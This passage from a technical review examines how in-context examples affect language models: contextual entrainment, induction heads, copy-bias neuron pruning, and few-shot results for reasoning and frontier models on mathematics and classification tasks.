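A model can also repeat part of an example without inferring anything about the task. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any token in the prompt, even an irrelevant one, becomes more likely to appear in the output. They call this contextual entrainment. For instance, putting "Japan is in Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" makes "Asia" a more likely next word, and so does putting just the word "Asia" there.

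They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, including one instruction-tuned model, on factual questions. Before each question they put a related fact, an unrelated fact, a false statement or one randomly chosen word. In every setting, the models gave the added word a higher probability, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The increase was larger for false statements than for true ones, so meaning affects its size, but it also occurred with random words, so it doesn't require a meaningful statement.

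A large increase doesn't necessarily change the answer, because most of these words start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%. In a test on capital cities with Llama 3.1 8B, the distracting capital rose from an average rank of about 1,757 among possible next tokens to about 38. The correct capital stayed in first place, favoured by more than 2,000 to 1. In classification, a smaller increase can change the answer, because a model may give two labels almost equal probabilities without an example.

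An added fact can also help. When asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favoured words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about the Russian language came first, it favoured "Spanish". The added sentence named the wrong language but made clear that the answer should be a language.

Niu and colleagues then looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B responsible for entrainment. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry out attention. The researchers trained on-off switches to find a small group of heads whose removal would make the model favour the correct answer over the distracting one. They needed to switch off 3% to 10% of the heads, depending on the type of fact. For capital cities, they switched off 36 heads, and the distracting capital fell back to an average rank of about 1,290.

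Turning off the heads largely removed the effect. Even with the distracting fact present, the model then favoured the correct capital more strongly than the intact model had without any distraction. The search had optimised for this preference, so the selected heads may do more than produce entrainment.

Switching off those 36 heads also didn't improve the model's results on other tasks when the prompt contained one example. The share of cases with the right answer among the model's top three fell slightly, from 73.6% to 72.0% in spelling correction and from 74.4% to 73.0% in translation. Different types of fact involved different heads, so switching off another set might have helped, but these results provide no evidence that entrainment was hurting performance on either task.

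### How induction heads differ

If a prompt contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Niu and colleagues describe work that found these heads first in very small models, where they could continue even a meaningless sequence of tokens, and later in Llama 3 8B.

Entrainment makes a word such as "Asia" more likely no matter where in the prompt it appeared, even if the earlier text doesn't recur. Meaning also influences entrainment more than it influences this kind of literal copying.

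The difference matters in a classification prompt. Suppose the instruction lists both labels, the example ends "Label: urgent" and the new message ends "Label:". Entrainment should make both labels more likely, because both appear in the instruction. The example repeats "urgent", but Niu and colleagues compared words that were present with words that were absent, so their results don't show how much a second occurrence adds. An induction head should favour "urgent", because it is the only word that has followed "Label:". This is a plausible cause of label copying, though Niu and colleagues did not test it on classification prompts.

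### Entrainment, accuracy and model size

In a follow-up with 26 models, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that whole sentences also become more likely once they have appeared in the prompt. They measured the effect on accuracy by putting one statement before a factual question such as "Which country is Tokyo in?". The statement was either true and about something else ("Paris is part of France") or false and about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France"):

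| Model | No statement | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

A true statement about something else is the closest of these to a correct example. It lowered the base models' scores by 13 to 49 points, but the instruction-tuned models' scores by at most 7. This is good evidence that instruction tuning reduces the harm, though the task was recalling facts rather than classifying.

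Some of these losses may come from the form of the answers, because the scoring looked for the expected answer in the model's text. The instruction-tuned Gemma's score fell from 80.8% to 53.2% when the added statement was the model's own earlier answer. Repeating that answer would have kept the score unchanged, so the model must have replied differently, perhaps without restating the answer.

Liu and Chu found a set of heads, 2% to 4% of the total, that contributed to entrainment across many types of fact. Switching them off roughly halved entrainment. It also raised average accuracy when the prompt included a true statement from 60.7% to 64.5%, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 58.8%. The instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to the 82.8% it had scored without any statement.

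This comes closer than the other measurements to showing that entrainment causes wrong answers. But the base version of Gemma, which had the largest loss, recovered only from 7.8% to 9.3%, and random heads did slightly better, so most of its loss must have had another cause.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Liu and Chu found that entrainment weakened as models grew. Including an opinion statement in the prompt multiplied its probability per token by about 50 in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and by about 29 in the 32-billion-parameter model. However, larger models responded more to the prompt's general content, and were more likely to favour other statements on similar topics that were not in the prompt.

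*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports a similar split in two older families of base models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Related statements had a weaker effect in larger models, but irrelevant statements and random words had a stronger one. For related statements, the distracting word's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) rose by 4.78 in the smallest Pythia model and by 3.69 in the largest. The effect of false statements also fell with model size, whereas it rose slightly in Liu and Chu's study.

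A worked example is usually related to the new input, so these results somewhat support the claim that small models copy more. But the decline is modest, given that the largest models had about 30 to 50 times as many parameters as the smallest.

### Removing neurons that favour copying

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, tried to reduce copying by removing individual neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. They count a wrong answer as a copying error if it is also the answer to one of the examples.

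To find the neurons responsible, the researchers had models count the vowels in words after seeing a few examples. When a model wrongly repeated a number from an example, they estimated how much each neuron had contributed to the model giving the copied answer rather than the correct one. They then removed the 1% to 10% of neurons in one layer that contributed most, choosing the layer and percentage based on results from further vowel-counting questions. They removed the same neurons in all the other tests.

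These are the accuracies with one example, in percent, before and after removing the neurons:

| Model | Convert to uppercase | Singular to plural | Antonym | Country to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24 → 53 | 27 → 30 | 6 → 19 | 11 → 11 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 61 → 78 | 34 → 38 | 49 → 52 | 19 → 22 |
| BLOOM 560M | 76 → 81 | 30 → 36 | 42 → 47 | 18 → 22 |
| BLOOM 1.1B | 65 → 69 | 40 → 44 | 57 → 61 | 28 → 32 |
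| OPT 350M | 24 → 51 | 28 → 33 | 20 → 29 | 11 → 13 |
| OPT 2.7B | 4 → 12 | 35 → 40 | 64 → 64 | 25 → 30 |
| Mamba 130M | 9 → 73 | 25 → 25 | 20 → 20 | 8 → 10 |
| Mamba 370M | 55 → 83 | 34 → 41 | 45 → 51 | 31 → 36 |

Most of the gains were a few points, but some on the uppercase task were very large. On that task, OPT 350M scored 51% with the selected neurons removed and 23% with random neurons removed. In GPT-2 Small, removing random neurons raised the score from 24% to 34%, so about a third of the gain there didn't depend on choosing the right neurons.

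The gains don't vary consistently with model size. On the uppercase task, the smaller model in each family gained more, but on country capitals the larger ones gained as much or more. All these models are small and old by today's standards. Ali and colleagues also report improvements for Llama 2 and Llama 3 on sentiment classification.

Adding a second example raised GPT-2 Small's uppercase score from 24% to 96%, a much larger gain than removing neurons gave. The Bayesian explanation is that after "a → A", the task could be to capitalize each letter or to write "A" every time, and a second example rules out the constant answer. Copying neurons and uncertainty about the task may therefore be two descriptions of the same error, one in terms of the model's parts and the other in terms of what it has inferred.

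The definition of a copying error works less well for classification, because if the prompt has an example from every class, any wrong label counts as copied, whatever caused the mistake. Ali and colleagues' tables also have no zero-shot scores, so they show that removing neurons can improve one-shot accuracy, but not that the example had lowered it.

Removing a copying component doesn't always remove the preference for the copied answer. When Yang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that favoured that answer in their test with made-up words, copying became less likely, but the preference remained.

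### Telling the explanations apart

For the stranded traveller's message, each explanation predicts a different kind of error. If the model infers the wrong task, it should label other travel messages "urgent". If it mainly updates its estimate of label frequency, it should label more borderline messages "urgent", on any topic. Induction heads and entrainment should also favour "urgent" whatever the topic, but they should respond differently to changes in the wording.

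Three changes to the prompt could separate these explanations. The predictions follow from how each process works, and the studies above didn't test them on classification prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Wrong task inferred | Induction heads | Entrainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an urgent example on another topic | Travel errors should fall | Little change | Little change |
| End the example with "Category:" but keep "Label:" for the new message | Little change | Copying should weaken | Little change |
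| Remove the example but mention "urgent" again in the instruction | Travel errors should disappear | Copying should disappear | Some bias towards "urgent" should remain |

A change in the answers would still leave some doubt about the cause, because several processes can operate at once. A stronger test would use messages that a chat model classifies correctly without the example and wrongly with it. If switching off the suspected heads or neurons restored the correct answers, and switching off random ones did not, the cause would be fairly clear.

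Niu et al. and Liu and Chu ran most of this test on factual questions, and Ali et al. ran part of it on short word tasks. None of them traced a measured one-shot drop in classification performance to a particular component of the model. A drop like Llama 3.3 70B's on news articles could therefore have happened because the model inferred the wrong task, copied a label, or gave an answer that ended before it reached a conclusion.

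## Tests on reasoning models and other strong chat models

Many of the drops described so far come from base models or from small or older chat models. Stronger models might be harder to mislead because they follow instructions more closely or work through a problem before answering. In tests, worked solutions can lower reasoning models' scores in mathematics, but strong models usually gain from several examples when they classify by unfamiliar criteria.

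### Examples for a model that could already chat

URIAL is a prompt that makes a base model behave like a chat assistant. It contains a set of rules and three sample questions with carefully written answers. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, also gave it to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which was a chat assistant already. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in which GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10:

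| Prompt | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.92 | 7.18 | 7.55 |
| Rules only | 7.80 | 7.15 | 7.48 |
| Rules and one example | 7.54 | 6.82 | 7.18 |
| Rules and two examples | 7.70 | 6.84 | 7.27 |
| Rules and three examples | 7.58 | 6.48 | 7.21 |

The paper reports that more examples led to larger declines, but in the averages almost the whole drop occurs with the first example. The one-example score is an average over the three possible examples, so it doesn't depend on one unlucky choice. (The 6.48 in the last row is probably a misprint for 6.84, which would give the stated average.)

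In another version, Zhao and colleagues kept the three sample questions but removed their answers. The score for the first answer fell to 4.29 because the model sometimes answered the sample questions as well as the real one. They report this behaviour only for the version without answers, so it may not explain the smaller drop with complete examples. The test covers one small model from 2023 and measures conversation, so it is mainly of historical interest.

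### DeepSeek's advice against examples

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train it to do this largely by rewarding correct final answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of its reasoning model of the same name. The company advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples.

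The paper makes this statement in its list of limitations, without figures. According to a more cautiously worded appendix, DeepSeek removed the examples from the usual prompts for three benchmarks because worked reasoning in them "may hurt" the model. DeepSeek kept three examples for DROP, a reading test, and R1 still scored higher on it than the other models in the comparison. That result doesn't show whether the examples helped or hurt, because there is no zero-shot score on the same test.

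*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's guide for its o-series reasoning models recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for step-by-step reasoning or demonstrate it. The advice may not apply to the kind of example used in classification, a short message with a label, because it contains no such reasoning.

### Worked solutions in mathematics

Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek's claim on five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Each example was DeepSeek-R1's full solution, including its reasoning, to a problem similar to the test question.

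A single example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% on AIME and 1–5% on GPQA, and three examples lowered it by up to 35% and 8%, respectively. The individual AIME figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems, but accuracy fell in all five models on both tests. The examples' unfamiliar style is an unlikely cause, since two of the models had learned to reason from R1's solutions.

Wang and colleagues blame two faults in the models, copying steps from problems that looked similar and failing to carry over the useful part of the method. Their evidence for both is individual cases, and the main case of copying is unconvincing. In that case, the example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem was about eight-digit multiples of 22 made from the same digits. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must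 each add up to 18.

Wang and colleagues treat this as an idea wrongly carried over from the example, but it is correct, so if the model got the problem wrong, its mistake was somewhere else. A number is divisible by 11 only if those two sums are equal or differ by a multiple of 11. All eight digits add up to 36, so the sums must be 18 and 18 or 29 and 7. Four different digits can't add up to 7, so both sums must be 18.

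In a second experiment, the model reasoned with the example in the prompt. The researchers then removed the example and had the model answer from the question and its reasoning. Accuracy improved but stayed below the zero-shot score, so the example seems to have damaged the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion with models from the same family. They tested five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, using six sets of mathematics problems. Five worked examples raised accuracy in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and problem set, and they report that one example worked even better.

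The two studies probably disagree because the models in the second did so badly without examples. With a plain prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model solved only 10% of the AIME 2024 problems, while an 8-billion-parameter model solved 36.7%. The larger model reconsidered its work an average of 414 times per problem. With five examples, that average fell below three, and the model's accuracy rose to 43.3%. On another dataset, models given the plain prompt often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning.

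The examples therefore seem to have repaired models that weren't working properly. The exceptions support this reading, because all four losses were in the 8-billion-parameter model, which had by far the best zero-shot scores on the three hardest datasets. On AIME, five examples lowered that model's accuracy from 36.7% to 23.3%.

Ordinary chat models show a similar pattern. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B solved reasoning problems best with no examples, while the older and larger Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B improved with them. The paper concludes that examples mainly show capable models how to format an answer. On these problems, a model's training predicted the effect of examples better than its size did.

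### A reasoning model on product reviews

DeepSeek's claim doesn't hold for every task. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, had seven models rate 551 Amazon reviews on a five-point scale from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | 0 examples | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 91.3 | 82.6 |
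| R1 distilled, 70B | 60.3 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 79.3 |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 58.4 | 57.2 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| R1 distilled, 8B | 54.5 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.9 | 71.1 | 77.0 | 80.6 | 81.3 |

The distilled models are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. R1 did better with every number of examples than with none. Four other models scored slightly lower with five examples than with none, but the drops were small enough that they could be due to chance. With 30 examples, all seven models had gained at least 8 points.

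The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Huang and Wang drew only one set of examples for each column, and R1's score fell by almost 9 points between 30 and 50 examples. They also sampled the models' answers with some randomness.

The models may have learned from the examples where the annotators drew the line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive". Those two classes made up more than 80% of the reviews. The prompt listed the labels but didn't define them, so a model could interpret a review correctly and still misjudge how much enthusiasm counted as strong.

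### Conventions that a model has to learn

That dividing line is a convention, so general knowledge isn't enough to determine where it falls. Solving an AIME problem requires no knowledge of such a convention, so an example can add only a method, which a strong model may already have. This difference explains much of the disagreement between these studies.

Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, tested six frontier models on a task with many labeling conventions. The models had to decide which of nine "cognitive bias triggers" appeared in each of 50 news articles. Authority Bias, for instance, applies only when a credential takes the place of evidence, so an article that cites a health agency for a fact doesn't qualify.

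Every prompt defined each trigger in one line. Some also included three or ten fully annotated articles, and the researchers averaged over three random draws of these. The scores are micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all nine triggers before calculating F1, so that common triggers count for more:

| Model | 0 examples | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.448 | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.543 | 0.637 | 0.679 |
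| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.636 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.643 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.685 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.680 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two weakest models without examples, gained the most from ten examples. Averaged article by article, they improved by 22.5 and 17.1 points. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 also improved significantly, but the gains of GPT-5.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 could be due to chance. With three examples, only DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved significantly, so a single example would probably have added little for most of the models.

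Part of the gain could come from learning how common each trigger is. The Illusory Truth trigger occurs in 45 of the 50 articles, so a model could score well on it by always answering yes. But this trigger alone can't explain the whole gain, because one category out of nine can raise macro F1 by at most 0.111, and macro F1 rose by 0.158 in DeepSeek-V4 and 0.112 in Claude Opus 4.8.

Even with ten examples, the models didn't fully learn the labeling conventions. They found Authority Bias in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the reference labels. Of the passages they marked that no annotator had marked for any trigger, 59% contained a word such as "expert" or "study", compared with 26% of random stretches of text. The models were relying on a surface feature they associated with the trigger's name, rather than copying content from an example.

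The annotators had worked from a full codebook, but the models saw only its one-line definitions. Examples can partly substitute for fuller instructions, so they might have helped less if the models had seen the full codebook.

### Learning altered arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic so that prior knowledge would help the models even less. In one version "+" means multiplication, and in another a constant is added to every result. The models had to work out the change from solved problems.

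GPT-5's accuracy rose from 19.8% with no examples to 73.7% with 8 and 87.7% with 512. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions, so GPT-5 could get its starting score without any insight. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned almost nothing from any number of examples. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 57.7%, and the 72-billion-parameter version only 51.3%.

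A single example usually fit more than one rule. "4 + 3 = 12" fits both the rule that "+" means multiplication and the rule that every result is 5 too high, but the two rules give different answers to "6 + 2". To see how often this mattered, O'Brien and colleagues had another model turn each explanation into a short program and checked whether the program reproduced the examples and the answer. Counting every rule that passed this check as correct raised GPT-5's one-example accuracy by 59 points. The difference almost vanished with 16 or more examples.

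GPT-5 was therefore often wrong after one example without having copied anything. It had found a rule that fitted the example but wasn't the one the researchers intended. Stating the intended rule removes this ambiguity. With the rule and no examples, GPT-5 scored 83.7%, about the same as with 64 examples and no rule.

Familiar symbols made learning much harder. After eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 28.8% right when "+" and the other signs exchanged meanings, and 96.4% when arbitrary letters stood for the operations.

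O'Brien and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did well because it could reason about the unfamiliar rules before answering, but they didn't test this. Reasoning doesn't always help a model learn from examples. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), chat models had to infer patterns from examples in nine benchmarks. They scored about 5 percentage points lower when they reasoned first than when they answered directly, and the gap grew with more examples. That comparison left out models trained specifically to reason, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

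### Models that repeated an example's answer

Few studies in this group directly report models copying answers from the examples in the prompt. One that does is *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to extract quantities such as an energy level from large grids of simulated physics measurements. Almost every prompt contained three grids with their answers, followed by a new grid. In preliminary tests, the models sometimes "regurgitated answers of examples" instead of analysing the new data.

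Wong and colleagues don't report how often the copying happened or in which models. Their preliminary tests included older models that don't reason before answering, so the newer ones may not have done it. Because they ran no zero-shot comparison, their tests can't show whether the copying lowered scores.

They made sure that no new question had the same answer as an example, so a model couldn't get a question right by copying. This safeguard won't work for a classification test, because the examples and the new inputs share the same few labels.

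### The missing one-example comparison

The studies cited here don't show whether one labelled example still lowers classification accuracy in the newest models, because none compares zero examples with exactly one on a classification task in the models that *BAIT* tested or in newer ones. *BAIT* goes from zero examples straight to three, and the study of Amazon reviews goes from zero to five. *MATHEMAGIC* and *From Harm to Help* used single examples, but for arithmetic, mathematics and science questions. The AG News test with one example used older chat models that answer without reasoning first.
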